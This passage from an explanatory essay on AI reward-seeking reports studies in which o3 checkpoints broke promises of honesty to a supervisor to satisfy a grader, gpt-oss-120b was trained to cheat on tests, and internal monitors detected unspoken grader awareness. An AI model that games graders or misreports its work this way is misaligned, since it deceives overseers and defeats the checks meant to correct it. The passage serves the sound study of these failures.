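They then applied it to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete a coding task only by breaking the promise. The share of broken promises was:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
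|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described the leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. The late model broke its promises about as often before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not create the dishonesty in this test. However, the belief that the grader rewards honesty nearly removed it.

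Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preferences on harmless matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They responded to conflicts between the other authorities much as before, so they had not merely become more responsive to documents in general. The trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

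Training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had a similar effect. The average shift in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results show that reinforcement learning can make a model follow the grader, but they don't show that following the grader is the simpler goal. A model that learns to cheat has been rewarded for satisfying the grader in cases where that conflicted with doing the task. The growth during the o3 run could have the same cause if some of its training tasks rewarded shortcuts. It could also have come from a better understanding of graders, which would make the signal-based goal easier to represent. Højmark and colleagues do not distinguish models that seek approval for its own sake from those that seek it to protect another goal, so the test also cannot distinguish a pure reward-seeker from Hubinger's schemer.

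Other evidence suggests that current models have a concept of the grader that a goal could point to. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompts nor the model's writing mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Carlsmith's assumption that the relevant concepts already exist therefore looks reasonable for such models, in which case only the pointers to those concepts would add complexity.

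Nobody has measured this, or compared the sharpness, margin, rank or parameter volume of a model that follows the task with those of an otherwise similar model that follows the grader. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b would be a natural place to start, because their targets are known. But Højmark and colleagues trained each version towards a different target, and a fair comparison would need models that fit the same training data equally well.
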